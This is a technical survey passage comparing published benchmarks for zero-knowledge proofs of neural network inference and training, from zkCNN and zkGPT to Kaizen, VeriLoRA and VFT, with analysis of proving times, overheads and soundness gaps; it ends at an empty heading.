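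## Developers' benchmarks of proving a forward pass

Every training step includes a forward pass, so the time needed to prove inference is a lower bound on the time needed to prove a training step with the same prover, model and number of tokens. Proving a training step also involves proving the backward pass and the weight update, and committing to the updated weights.

### From image classifiers to a 13-billion-parameter model

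Liu, Xie and Zhang designed zkCNN (2021) for convolutional networks, which classify images by sliding small grids of weights across them. It adapts the GKR protocol, which passes claims backwards from layer to layer. In the original protocol, each layer can read values only from the layer before it, so the prover has to relay a late layer's committed weights through all the earlier ones. In zkCNN, every layer can read its weights directly from the committed input. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) ran zkCNN on a 192-core server, where it took 67 seconds to prove the classification of one image by VGG16, a network with about 15 million weights. The proof was 345 KB and took about two milliseconds to check.

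Language models are larger, and their attention layers contain many exponentials. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang presented zkLLM, which has two new components. According to Peng and colleagues, tlookup handles non-linear operations on whole arrays of numbers, and zkAttn handles attention and softmax. Both suit graphics processors because they apply the same operation to many values at once. Xia and colleagues list a time of 803 seconds for proving a forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens on a single A100 with 40 GB of memory, or 0.39 seconds per token. The proof is under 200 KB.

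### GPT-2 on ordinary processors

Most later benchmarks use GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million weights in 12 identical blocks. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports proving GPT-2 inference in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core Intel Xeon server with 200 GB of memory, about 185 times faster than ZKML, an earlier general-purpose system. Verification took 0.35 seconds, and the proof was 101 KB. The matrices in the benchmark have 32 rows, which implies an input of 32 tokens and a proving time of 0.68 seconds per token.

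Part of the gain came from proving the matrix products faster. Thaler's protocol normally takes several field multiplications per matrix entry. Qu and colleagues store all values as 16-bit integers, so the prover can calculate many of the possible products in advance and then mostly add. The prover also skips the zeros that pad each dimension to a power of two. The time to prove all of GPT-2's matrix products on one processor thread fell from 9.8 to 1.5 seconds.

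Each division or square root takes only one range check in zkGPT, so most of the remaining work comes from rounding. Qu and colleagues reduce this work with constraint fusion, which merges two successive roundings into one. For a normalization layer with 32 tokens and 768 values per token, this cuts the number of roundings from 49,248 to 24,608. However, fusing the search for the largest attention score with the exponential that follows would be impractical, because the combined function would take 32 scores of 16 bits each and need a lookup table with 2⁵¹² rows.

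The other improvement, circuit squeeze, helps the prover use many processor cores. A prover that works backwards through the layers has to finish one sumcheck before it starts the next, and each is too small to use all the cores. Circuit squeeze lets the prover prove all the layers at the same time, which is possible because it has already run the model and committed to the rounded results of every layer. This reduced the time for the layer sumchecks from 20.3 to 5.7 seconds.

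Lookups, including the range checks for rounding, take 12.1 of the remaining 21.8 seconds. This supports the theoretical expectation that operations on individual values dominate the proof. Using 16-bit integers had little effect on the model's output in inference. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 29.3 to 29.5 on one standard dataset.

### Proving a whole sequence at once

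A language model generates text one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. If a prover makes a separate proof for each token, covering the full text so far each time, it has to process 1 + 2 + … + 512 = 131,328 positions for a 512-token sequence. Two systems from 2026 avoid this repetition by proving the finished sequence in one pass.

The method works because of the causal mask, the rule that a token cannot attend to later ones. Suppose a model has continued "The cat" with "sat down", and each word is one token. In a single forward pass over all four words, the output at "cat" depends only on "The cat", so it matches the output from which the model originally chose "sat". The output at "sat" likewise determines "down". The prover shows that the pass is correct and that each generated word was the model's top choice at the preceding position. For 512 tokens,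 the prover processes 512 positions, 256 times fewer than before.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the computer security conference CCS, uses this approach to prove about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for the 270-million-weight Gemma 3. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. According to Xia and colleagues, the proving rates are peaks on the faster of two CPU servers. Splitting the work between several machines raises the rate to 1,855 tokens a minute but does not necessarily reduce the total computation.

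The software's project page, Lagrange Labs' *DeepProve*, lists results for sequences of 512 tokens on a 24-core server with 504 GB of memory. GPT-2 took 7.6 minutes to prove and 1.3 seconds to verify, with a proof of 10.7 MiB. Gemma 3 took 19 minutes to prove and 4.3 seconds to verify, with a proof of 27 MiB. The proving times correspond to 67 and 27 tokens a minute, less than half the peak rates in the paper.

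*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to AI agents, which alternate between generating text and calling outside tools. One proof covers the whole transcript, and additional proofs show that the tool results are authentic. For GPT-2 and a transcript of 512 tokens, proving took 0.40 seconds per token and verification took 0.42 seconds in total. Xia and colleagues cite a later version of the preprint that gives 0.30 seconds per token on an Intel Xeon server. In a test with a coding assistant, the complete proof took 99.74 seconds.

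To prove a finished transcript in a single pass, Wang and colleagues derive the scale for converting values to integers from the weights alone. If the scale depended on the largest value in the whole sequence, a later token could change how earlier values round, and the pass would no longer reproduce the original choices.

zkAgent reports a 767-fold speedup over zkGPT, but most of it probably comes from eliminating the repeated passes, which account for a factor of 256 in the simple count above. The DeepProve project page similarly lists zkGPT at about 0.05 tokens a second, which treats its whole 21.8-second pass as the proof of one token. Per position processed, the proving time is 0.68 seconds for zkGPT and 0.40 seconds for zkAgent, on different servers.

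Only the second comparison matters for training, because a language model in training processes each text in a single pass and predicts the next token at every position, so there are no repeated passes to eliminate.

### Splitting one proof into many

Adding processor cores does not always speed up a prover much. When Sanjaya and colleagues ran zkGPT on 64 tokens, it took 160.5 seconds with 16 threads and 147.7 seconds with 192, because the additional threads spent most of their time waiting for data from memory. Peak memory use was 240.5 GB, about a thousand times the size of GPT-2's weights in 16-bit format, and rose to 532.4 GB for 256 tokens.

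Sanjaya and colleagues divide the model into groups of layers and prove each group separately. The prover first commits to the activations at every boundary between groups. These shared commitments link neighboring proofs, just as commitments to weights link training steps. The prover adds enough random masking to hide the activations when both proofs open the commitment. It can then generate all the proofs in parallel.

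With 12 groups, one for each block of GPT-2, the proving time for 64 tokens fell from 147.7 to 30.6 seconds. Verification took 0.27 seconds, and the combined proof was 269 KB. For 256 tokens, the fastest arrangement also split the sequence into four parts, giving 48 proofs. Proving took 88.5 seconds and verification 2.9 seconds, and the combined proof was about 2.1 MB. Finer splits can slow proving, because each adds commitments and leaves fewer threads per proof. Dividing the 64-token sequence in two raised the proving time from 30.6 to 43.3 seconds.

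Using more threads shortens the proving time but takes more processor time per token. With 16 threads, the 12-group version took 55.9 seconds for 64 tokens, or 14 core-seconds per token. With 192 threads it took 30.6 seconds, or 92 core-seconds per token. The shorter time would suit someone waiting for a chatbot's answer, but a developer proving thousands of training batches would do better to run many jobs on a few cores each. Memory limits how many jobs can run at once, because the 12-group version needed 211 GB when all the proofs ran together on the full machine. Proving the groups one after another reduced the peak to 31.9 GB but took 288.5 seconds.

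Other researchers also divide the work into smaller units. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds separate protocols for individual operations, which developers can combine to suit different architectures. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a layer-by-layer prover with very small proofs, about 83 KB in total for 12 layers, but it measures full blocks only up to a width of 128, while GPT-2 has a width of 768. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, an article by the Italian IT company noze, notes that the time to prove attention rose from 0.9 seconds at width 16 to 184 seconds at width 256. *NanoZK*'s figure of 68 seconds per block at GPT-2's width is a projection that assumes a speedup on a graphics processor.

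### Attestable's claim

On 11 August 2026, the start-up Attestable announced a $20 million seed round and said it had made zero-knowledge proofs practical for AI. Its main example is Gemma 4 31B, which has 31 billion parameters, 250 times as many as GPT-2. According to the company's technical post, as quoted by noze, a single Nvidia H100 handled 53 tokens a second on one sequence of 16,000 tokens and 77 a second on four sequences of 4,000. The proofs were between 4.35 and 7.92 MiB, and verification on an ordinary processor took 157 to 648 milliseconds.

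The difference between the two rates is plausible. Both tests cover about 16,000 tokens, but the four short sequences together have only a quarter as many attention scores as the long one.

Attestable calls these figures "alpha results" and expects to improve them. The prover accepts at most 16,000 tokens, one sixteenth of the model's normal limit. It also converts matrix products to 8-bit integers, so the proof applies to an 8-bit version of the model. According to the post, the proof covers the non-linear operations in floating point, which would be unusual among the systems described here.

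Outsiders could not check Attestable's claims as of 12 August. noze found that the company had not disclosed its proof system, the finite field that system uses or a security analysis, so nobody could assess the claimed 100 bits of security. Attestable also had not released what a third party would need to repeat the benchmark, and its post gave neither the total proving time nor the memory required. Xia and colleagues include Attestable's figures in their later survey but mark the source as a vendor blog post without peer review. The figures are therefore weaker evidence than the timings for zkGPT or zkComposer, whose methods are published.

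### Seconds per token

The table converts the reported results to seconds of proving per token processed. The two rows for DeepProve's peak rates have no sequence length because each is the best rate across several lengths.

| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | One A100, 40 GB | 0.39 |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 32 | 16-core server | 0.68 |
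| DeepProve, paper | GPT-2 | Peak rate | Processor-based server | 0.34 |
| DeepProve, paper | Gemma 3, 270 million | Peak rate | Processor-based server | 0.70 |
| DeepProve, project page | GPT-2 | 512 | 24-core server | 0.89 |
| DeepProve, project page | Gemma 3, 270 million | 512 | 24-core server | 2.2 |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 512 | Xeon server | 0.30–0.40 |
| zkComposer | GPT-2 | 64 | 192-core server | 0.48 |
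| zkComposer | GPT-2 | 256 | 192-core server | 0.35 |
| Attestable (unverified) | Gemma 4 31B | 16,000 | One H100 | 0.019 |

These rows cannot be used to rank the systems. The model in the zkLLM row is about a hundred times larger than GPT-2, yet its proving time per token is similar. Much of that is due to the hardware. Qu and colleagues estimate that an A100 has about 30 times the computing power of their 16-core processor. Larger models also have wider matrices, for which the proof takes less computation relative to the arithmetic. Dividing each figure by the number of parameters would therefore unfairly favor systems tested on large models over those tested on small ones.

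The systems also prove different parts of the computation. Gailly and colleagues describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and say that zkLLM concentrates on particular components such as softmax. Their own proof covers the steps from converting tokens into numbers to choosing each next token. Precision also varies. zkGPT uses 16-bit integers, DeepProve's published accuracy test uses 12-bit integers, and Attestable's system uses 8-bit matrix products. Fewer bits mean smaller lookup tables and less computation for range checks.

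Two tests of the same software, zkGPT, gave very different results. Qu and colleagues' figure is 0.68 seconds per token on 16 cores, while Sanjaya and colleagues' run on 192 cores works out at 2.3 seconds per token. The second test used a longer input, and its timing includes committing to the model's weights. Qu and colleagues' breakdown of their 21.8-second total includes a commitment to the supplied results, such as quotients and roots, but none to the weights, which may explain part of the gap. Full training needs a new commitment to the weights at every step, so timings that include one are closer to the time needed to prove a training step.

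### Overhead depends on the baseline

Attestable's 53 tokens a second is about as fast as an ordinary chatbot writes. But generating one answer at a time uses only a small part of a graphics processor's computing power, so comparing the speeds understates how much computation the proof adds.

To generate one token, the processor has to read all the model's weights from memory, and reading each weight takes much longer than the two or so operations that use it. In a training step or a forward pass over a finished text, the processor handles thousands of tokens together and reuses each weight, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit.

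The overhead in the zkLLM benchmark depends heavily on whether the 803-second proof is compared with generating 2,048 tokens one by one or with processing them in a single forward pass. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) gives the ordinary inference time for the 13-billion-parameter model as less than 0.1 seconds per token. At 0.1 seconds, generating the tokens would take 205 seconds, and the proof would take about four times as long. A single forward pass over them takes about 2 × 13 × 10⁹ × 2,048 ≈ 5.3 × 10¹³ operations. An A100 running at half its rated speed completes these in 0.34 seconds, so the proof takes about 2,400 times as long as the forward pass.

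The 0.1-second figure also makes the prover's overhead look lower than it would with faster software. The weights take up 26 GB in 16-bit format, and a 40 GB A100 can read about 1.5 terabytes a second, so well-optimized software could generate a token in roughly 17 milliseconds. The overhead would then be about 23 times relative to one-by-one generation, still one hundredth of the overhead relative to the single pass.

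The same estimate for Attestable gives an even wider range of overheads. The weights of Gemma 4 31B take up 62 GB in 16-bit format. The fastest version of the H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, enough to generate 54 tokens a second for one user. Attestable claims to prove tokens at almost exactly that rate, which implies an overhead of about 1×. Not counting the attention scores, the same chip at half its rated arithmetic speed could process about 8,000 tokens a second in a single large pass, which implies an overhead of about 150×.

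CPU servers have less arithmetic capacity that can sit idle, so the choice of baseline probably matters less for them. Sanjaya and colleagues measured 94.55 milliseconds for ordinary GPT-2 inference on the same machine where zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to produce a proof and zkComposer took 30.6 seconds. Proving therefore took about 1,560 times as long as inference with zkGPT and 320 times as long with zkComposer.

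## Developers' benchmarks of proving training steps

Developers have limited the work of proving a whole training step in two ways. Some prove complete updates of small networks with around 10 million weights. Others start from language models with billions of weights but train only the small set of weights that LoRA adds.

### The logistic-regression baseline

In 2023, Garg and colleagues built an early proof of training for logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no answer from a weighted sum of input features. Liang and colleagues describe it as a full proof of training. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh point out in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) that developers had built practical proofs mainly for such simple models, which clients have little reason to outsource.

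Proving logistic regression training avoids most of the difficulties of proving neural network training. Logistic regression applies one non-linear function per example, to turn the weighted sum into a probability, whereas a small image classifier can compute more than 100,000 non-linear values per image. The gradient in logistic regression is the difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer, multiplied by the input features, so there is no backward pass through layers. Proving times for logistic regression are therefore a poor guide to those for neural networks, even though the statement being proved is the same.

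### zkDL: stacking many steps into one proof

Sun and colleagues report that zkDL proves one training step of an eight-layer network in less than a second. The network has just over 10 million weights, all trainable, and each step uses 64 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. The proof covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update, and the prover runs on a graphics processor.

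Instead of a lookup table, zkDL uses equations for ReLU. For each value *z* that enters ReLU, the prover commits to its size *z*′ and a sign bit *s*, which is 1 for positive values and 0 for negative ones. Three equations then cover both passes:

*z* = *z*′ × (2*s* − 1), *a* = *z*′ × *s*, *g*ᵢₙ = *g*ₒᵤₜ × *s*.

Here *a* is ReLU's output, *g*ₒᵤₜ is the gradient for that output and *g*ᵢₙ is the gradient for the input. In the earlier example layer, the values before ReLU were 1 and −3, so their sizes are 1 and 3, with sign bits 1 and 0. If gradients of 5 and 7 arrive from the next layer, the 5 passes through and the 7 becomes 0. The verifier draws a random number *r*, and the prover adds the first equation, *r* times the second and *r*² times the third, so one check covers all three. The prover must also show that *z*′ is not negative and that *s* is 0 or 1. Otherwise it could describe −3 as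 a size of −3 with a sign bit of 1, and the negative value would pass through ReLU unchanged.

Because the prover commits to the values on both sides of each ReLU, it doesn't have to work through the layers in order. Sun and colleagues stack matrices of the same shape from different layers and training steps, and prove all their products with a single sumcheck. Stacking *N* products adds about log₂ *N* rounds. A run of 1,000 steps with eight layers has 8,000 forward products, and if they all have the same shape, one proof with about 13 extra rounds replaces 8,000 separate proofs. Stacking also shrinks the commitments, because their size in zkDL grows with the square root of the number of values. One commitment to 100 stacked matrices is a tenth the size of 100 separate commitments.

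Stacking steps mainly reduces proof size and verification work. The prover still has to commit to the values from every step and needs the activations and gradients from all the stacked steps when it makes the proof. The prover and verifier have to agree on the number of steps beforehand.

### Kaizen: one proof that grows with the run

In Kaizen, Abbaszadeh and colleagues use recursive composition, which lets the developer stop training after any iteration and have a complete proof of the run so far. An iteration here is one training step. The procedure is as follows:

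1. The prover commits to the dataset and the starting weights.
2. It runs one iteration of gradient descent on a small batch and commits to the new weights.
3. It proves, with a version of the GKR protocol adapted to gradient descent, that this iteration leads from the old weights to the new ones.
4. It makes another proof, which shows that a verifier would accept both the proof from step 3 and the running proof of all earlier iterations, and that the earlier iterations end at the weights where the new one begins.
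5. The result replaces the running proof, and the prover returns to step 2.

Step 4 adds work because the prover must also express the verifier's checks as constraints and prove them. These checks include replaying the sumcheck rounds, computing the hashes that replace the verifier's random draws, and checking the commitment openings. Abbaszadeh and colleagues designed commitments that the prover can aggregate across proofs. They report that Kaizen is 24 times faster than generic recursive proofs and has 27 times less memory overhead.

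The final proof is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to verify, regardless of the number of iterations or dataset size. If a 500,000-step run instead produced a separate proof of that size for each step, the verifier would have to download about 815 GB and spend 18 hours checking the proofs.

Recursion does not shorten the prover's work. In Kaizen's benchmark, each training iteration takes 15 minutes to prove for VGG-11, a convolutional network, with 10 million weights and 16 images per iteration. At this rate, proving a single pass through 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, would take 3,125 iterations and 33 days, and developers usually train for many passes.

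Srivastava and colleagues quote 22 minutes per iteration for the same network and batch size, from an earlier version of the Kaizen paper. The revised version gives 15 minutes and also evaluates a tree-based form of recursion. In a chain, the prover must finish the proof for all earlier iterations before it can add the next one. A tree lets it combine the proofs of neighboring iterations in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Both methods take 1,023 combinations for 1,024 iterations, but the tree needs only ten rounds if enough machines work in parallel. The developer can run the training first, which is comparatively fast, and then distribute the iterations among those machines.

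### Why the two times differ so much

zkDL and Kaizen have networks with about the same number of weights, but Kaizen takes 56 seconds per image and zkDL less than 0.016 seconds. This is a difference of at least 3,600 times.

Part of the gap comes from the architecture. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so it does more arithmetic per weight and produces more activations. On CIFAR-10 images (32 × 32 pixels), the convolutions in VGG-11 take about 153 million multiplications in the forward pass and produce about 150,000 ReLU inputs. If zkDL's network is fully connected, it uses each weight once per image, which takes about 10 million multiplications, and it produces roughly 7,000 ReLU inputs. The architecture would then explain a factor of 15 to 20.

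Hardware could explain a similar factor. If Kaizen's time comes from a 16-core server like the one Qu and colleagues rated at a thirtieth of an A100, architecture and hardware together account for a factor of 450 to 600. This leaves a factor of six to eight for recursion and other differences between the provers.

These rough estimates suggest that recursion is not the main reason for the gap. They also show that parameter count is a poor measure of the size of a proof, because two networks with 10 million weights can differ more than tenfold in the number of values the prover has to handle.

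### ZkAudit: the price of precision

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, which has two parts. In the first, the developer publishes commitments to the dataset and the final weights, along with proofs that training on the data produced the weights. In the second, an outsider can ask for any calculation on the committed data or weights, such as a search for a copyrighted work, and the developer proves that the answer is correct. A public source of random numbers determines the order of the training data, so the developer cannot choose an order that influences the model.

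The developers' benchmark measures the time to prove a training update to MobileNet v2, a compact image-recognition network, computed from a single image. The time depends on the scale factor used to convert real numbers to integers.

| Scale factor | Smallest step between numbers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹² | 1/4,096 | 47.5 seconds |
| 2¹³ | 1/8,192 | 87.8 seconds |
| 2¹⁴ | 1/16,384 | 167.0 seconds |
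| 2¹⁵ | 1/32,768 | 328.3 seconds |

In ZkAudit, each extra bit of precision nearly doubles the proving time, because the system uses lookup tables for rescaling and non-linear functions, and a larger scale factor requires larger tables. zkLLM and other systems that split values into digits avoid some of this growth.

Training needs more precision than inference, and the method of rounding also matters. Earlier provers for inference divided integers by discarding the remainder, so 7 divided by 4 became 1. ZkAudit rounds to the nearest integer with the constraint

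2*a* + *c* = 2*c* × *b* + *r*,

where *a* is the number to divide, *c* is the divisor, *b* is the result, and the remainder *r* must lie between 0 and 2*c* − 1. For 7 divided by 4, the left side is 18, which equals 8 × 2 + 2, so the result is 2. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues found that this change improved accuracy by up to 11%.

Softmax is another source of error. Suppose the correct probabilities for two classes are 1/3 and 2/3, and the scale factor is 1,000. The exponentials are 500 and 1,000 in scaled units, and their sum is 1,500. If the prover first converts the sum back to ordinary units, 1.5 rounds to 2, and the probabilities come out as 250 and 500, or 1/4 and 1/2. These do not add up to 1 and would distort the gradient for every weight. ZkAudit instead multiplies the exponentials by the scale factor again before dividing by 1,500, which gives 333 and 667.

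Each ZkAudit proof takes about 10 milliseconds to check. ZkAudit proves one batch at a time and does not combine the proofs recursively, so verification time grows with the length of the run. With one proof per step, a run of more than 13 steps would take longer to verify than Kaizen's single proof. But even 500,000 proofs would take less than an hour and a half to check, so for a regulator, proving time is a much greater obstacle than the lack of recursion.

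Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that an audit costs as little as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier, at cloud computing prices. They also describe how a developer can prove less by training only some of the layers, because the frozen layers before them need a proof of the forward pass but not the backward pass.

### VeriLoRA: fine-tuning models with up to 13 billion weights

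LoRA leaves the base model fixed, so developers can prove training steps for much larger models. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) published *VeriLoRA* at the security conference NDSS. They tested the system, which they had called zkLoRA in 2025, on six language models with between 3 and 13 billion weights, using one A100 with 80 GB of memory.

Training changes only two narrow matrices in each layer. These modify the value projection, the matrix that determines what information attention passes from one token to another. At rank 8, LoRA would train about 2 million weights in a model with 7 billion, or 0.03%. The update is plain gradient descent, so the prover doesn't have to prove the square roots and divisions that Adam uses.

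The proof still has to cover the frozen layers, because the gradients depend on every activation in the forward pass. The prover splits each attention score into five digits and looks up each digit separately in a table with 2¹⁶ rows. This takes far more proving work than updating the LoRA matrices.

Proving one step took from 122 seconds for the smallest model to 249 seconds for OPT-13B. Verification took 1.9 to 3.7 seconds. The reported proving times exclude the commitments, which took another 156 to 554 seconds. Including them would bring the total for OPT-13B to 803 seconds, more than three times the reported time. The developer can reuse the commitment to the frozen weights, but Liao and colleagues say that the commitments also cover intermediate computations, which change with every step. The time per step in a long run should therefore fall between the proving time alone and the total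 with all commitments.

Each of these steps uses only one text. Developers normally average the gradients from many texts before each update. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of texts, a step with a batch of 64 would take more than four hours to prove on the same chip. Some costs, such as opening the commitments to the frozen weights, may not grow that much. VeriLoRA produces a separate set of proofs for each step, so the verifier's work also grows with the number of steps. For OPT-13B, 1,000 steps would take 69 hours to prove and about an hour to verify, not counting the commitments.

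Proving time also depends on the length of the text. zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove only a forward pass over 2,048 tokens, while VeriLoRA took 249 seconds to prove a complete training step for a model of the same size. A prover with a similar design could hardly do more work in less than a third of the time, so VeriLoRA's training texts were probably much shorter.

The backward pass may also be incomplete. The 2025 version derives the gradients from formulas that omit the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. The formulas also treat normalization as a simple multiplication, although its derivative also depends on the average and spread of each token's activations. The list of non-linear operations to prove includes softmax but not its derivative, which the backward pass needs to carry gradients through the attention scores to earlier layers. If the software follows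 these formulas, it proves a simplified form of training, and an exact step would take longer to prove.

Other choices make the proof slower than necessary. Liao and colleagues use lookups to prove that one matrix is the transpose of another and to multiply matrices entry by entry, but sumcheck can handle both without lookups. For a transpose, the verifier only has to swap the coordinates of the point at which it opens the commitment. The published times are therefore not a reliable upper or lower limit on the time needed to prove an exact LoRA step. Xia and colleagues later timed the software themselves, but one of them, Taotao Wang, also worked on VeriLoRA.

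### VFT: faster steps with a less certain meaning

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, report much shorter times for their system, VFT. On a server with two to four 80 GB graphics processors, proving one LoRA step with 2,048-token texts takes 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. At rank 8, doubling the text length to 4,096 tokens raises the time to 40 seconds.

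VFT's proofs cover more than VeriLoRA's, including AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and the selection of training examples. The developer commits to the source and license of each example and can prove, for instance, that training used no more than a declared number of medical texts. Keeping the selection secret adds 6.4% to the proving time. Like Kaizen, VFT combines the step proofs recursively. Combining 10,000 of them took 8.7 minutes on four graphics processors, and the final 4.1 MB proof took 181 milliseconds to verify.

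Akgül and colleagues also measured how fixed-point numbers and approximate functions affect the trained model. Perplexity was 2.2% higher than with ordinary LoRA training at rank 8 and 2.9% higher at rank 16. Using more precise numbers reduced the difference at rank 8 to 2.1% but increased proving time to 18.9 seconds.

These times probably do not cover a complete training step of a large language model. Xia and colleagues list the size of the base model as not reported. Akgül and colleagues say that a step with rank 8 and texts of moderate length takes a few million constraints. But a single attention head computes 4.2 million scores for a text of 2,048 tokens, and a large model has hundreds of heads.

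The effect of the rank is also hard to explain. For the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in the earlier example, doubling the rank from 8 to 16 should add less than 1% to the arithmetic, but in VFT it adds 86% to the proving time. Most of the measured work therefore appears to depend on the added weights, which suggests that the proof covers little of the frozen model. The system attaches hashes to the frozen weights and to the activations, but a hash only fixes the activations and does not prove that the base model produced them.

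The batch size is also unclear. The default is 64 texts, but the time per step is given "at 2048 tokens", which could mean one text or 64. A pass through the main dataset of 200,000 examples would take 3,125 steps with batches of 64, but the measurements for one pass are based on 10,000 steps.

The tolerance is a more serious problem for security. According to its description, VFT accepts an update if each new weight differs from the correct value by no more than the permitted error in softmax, 0.003 by default, plus the rounding error. Adam typically changes a weight by about the learning rate, which is often around 0.0001 in LoRA training. Taken literally, the rule would let a dishonest developer change each weight by about 30 times as much as an honest step does, in any direction, at every step. A proof system could accept a loose approximation of softmax and still require the update to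 follow exactly from it, but that is not the rule described.

VFT does not name its base model or specify precisely which operations its constraints cover, so its times are weak evidence of how long it would take to prove fine-tuning of a model with billions of weights. They also do not show that proving a LoRA step has become seven or eight times faster since VeriLoRA.

### Proving that training was differentially private

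Some developers want to prove that their training also protected the privacy of the people in the data. Differential privacy limits how much any one example can influence the finished model. In the usual method, the developer computes a separate gradient for each example and clips it, scaling it down if its length exceeds a fixed limit. The developer then sums the gradients, adds random noise and updates the weights.

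Without clipping, a single matrix product gives the sum of the gradients over the whole batch, so the prover never has to handle an individual example's gradient. Clipping removes this advantage because the prover needs the length of each example's gradient. For 64 examples and a network with 11.2 million weights, a direct implementation would have to account for 717 million gradient values instead of 11.2 million. The prover must also show that it compared each length with the clipping limit and scaled the gradient correctly.

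The developer must not be able to choose the noise freely, because they might choose zeros, and the verifier must not know it, because they could subtract it. In one solution, the developer commits to a secret random number, the verifier then announces another, and the developer derives the noise from their sum. The developer also has to prove this derivation, including the conversion to the bell-shaped distribution that the method normally uses.

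Confidential-DPproof, published by Shamsabadi and colleagues in 2024, proves this kind of statement. It is the interactive protocol that takes around 100 hours in Liang and colleagues' comparison, for training on CIFAR-10. Xia and colleagues cite a later system, VeriDP, which takes between 0.34 and 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core, for networks with up to 11.2 million weights. At those rates, one pass through 50,000 examples would take between 5 and 118 hours. More cores could shorten this, but Xia and colleagues identify memory as VeriDP's main limit.

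Even 8.5 seconds is less than the 56 seconds per image that Kaizen needs for a network of similar size. This difference doesn't show that the privacy guarantee adds no proving time, because Xia and colleagues place VeriDP among the proofs that certify only a property of training, and the networks may also differ in how much work each image takes.

### The largest training steps with a proof

The table lists the steps as reported by the developers or in the survey by Xia and colleagues. A dash means that no hardware is specified for the reported figure.

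| System | Statement proved for each step | Model size | Data per step | Hardware | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Complete update of all weights | 10 million | 64 images | Graphics processor | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | Complete update of all weights, combined with all earlier steps | 10 million | 16 images | — | 15 minutes |
| ZkAudit | Gradient-descent update | MobileNet v2, about 3.5 million | 1 image | Cloud server | 47.5–328.3 seconds |
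| VeriLoRA | LoRA update of the value projections, base weights fixed | 3–13 billion | 1 text | One A100, 80 GB | 122–249 seconds, plus 156–554 seconds for commitments |
| VFT | LoRA update with AdamW within a tolerance, base weights fixed | Not reported | Texts of 2,048 tokens, number unclear | 2–4 graphics processors, 80 GB each | 16.8–31.2 seconds |
| VeriDP | Clipping and noise for differential privacy | Up to 11.2 million | Time given per example | One processor core | 0.34–8.5 seconds |

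None of these systems proves a training step that updates all the weights of a transformer, the architecture of current language models. The comparison by Xia and colleagues includes no such proof. Liang and colleagues consider proving every backward pass for a large language model impractical with current techniques. Akgül and colleagues describe a way to update selected rows and columns of the full matrices, but do not claim it is ready for full-parameter fine-tuning.

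The largest networks for which a complete update has been proved therefore have around 10 million weights. GPT-2 is about 12 times larger, and a language model with 7 billion weights is 700 times larger. VeriLoRA's tests on models of that size do not cover a complete update, because LoRA avoids most of the weight gradients and new commitments that full training requires.

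## Independent measurements and hardware acceleration

Most of the timings so far come from the people who built the provers. Xia and colleagues ran six public provers and measured where the time goes. They tested zkLLM, DeepProve and VeriLoRA on language models, and VeriDP on networks with up to about 100,000 weights. They ran Expander, a GKR prover, on one transformer block, and ZKTorch, which compiles models into proofs, on one feed-forward block. The study shares an author with VeriLoRA, so it is not independent of that prover.

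Xia and colleagues used a shared server with five 40 GB A100 cards and a dedicated server with one 80 GB A100. They normally did one warm-up run and took the median of three timed runs. However, the zkLLM result for 1,024 tokens comes from one run, the result for 2,048 tokens comes from two, and some of the longer DeepProve results also come from one or two. Because the provers differ in precision, field size and security level, they recommend comparing cost shares and trends instead of absolute times.

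They also timed seven kernels, the basic operations that take up most of a prover's time: sumcheck, lookups, field multiplication, multi-scalar multiplication (MSM), the number-theoretic transform (NTT), hashing and error-correcting codes. MSM computes the weighted sum of elliptic-curve points behind the commitments described earlier. The NTT is a finite-field version of the fast Fourier transform, and some provers use it to convert polynomials from one form to another. Hashing and error-correcting codes produce the other main type of commitment.

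### LoRA steps on longer texts

The table gives the results for VeriLoRA on the 80 GB card. Proving times exclude the one-off commitment to the frozen weights.

| Model | Tokens | Proving time | Verification time | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 64 | 38.0 s | 11.6 s | 13.6 GB |
| 7 billion | 512 | 76.1 s | 17.7 s | 18.5 GB |
| 7 billion | 2,048 | 253 s | 39.7 s | 39.9 GB |
| 13 billion | 64 | 44.7 s | 12.8 s | 20.6 GB |
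| 13 billion | 512 | 94.8 s | 20.2 s | 27.2 GB |
| 13 billion | 2,048 | 327 s | 46.9 s | 56.2 GB |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, proving 32 times as many tokens took less than seven times as long. Opening the commitments to the frozen weights took about 11.5 seconds at every length, while the time to open those to intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds. Longer texts spread the fixed work over more tokens, so proving time per token fell from 0.59 to 0.12 seconds. Most of this gain came at short lengths. Quadrupling the text from 512 to 2,048 tokens made the proof take 3.3 times as long.

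Verification was much slower than VeriLoRA's developers reported. Their highest figure for any model was 3.7 seconds, but Xia and colleagues measured 39.7 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens. At that rate, a verifier would need 11 hours to check 1,000 steps.

### Re-running zkLLM and DeepProve

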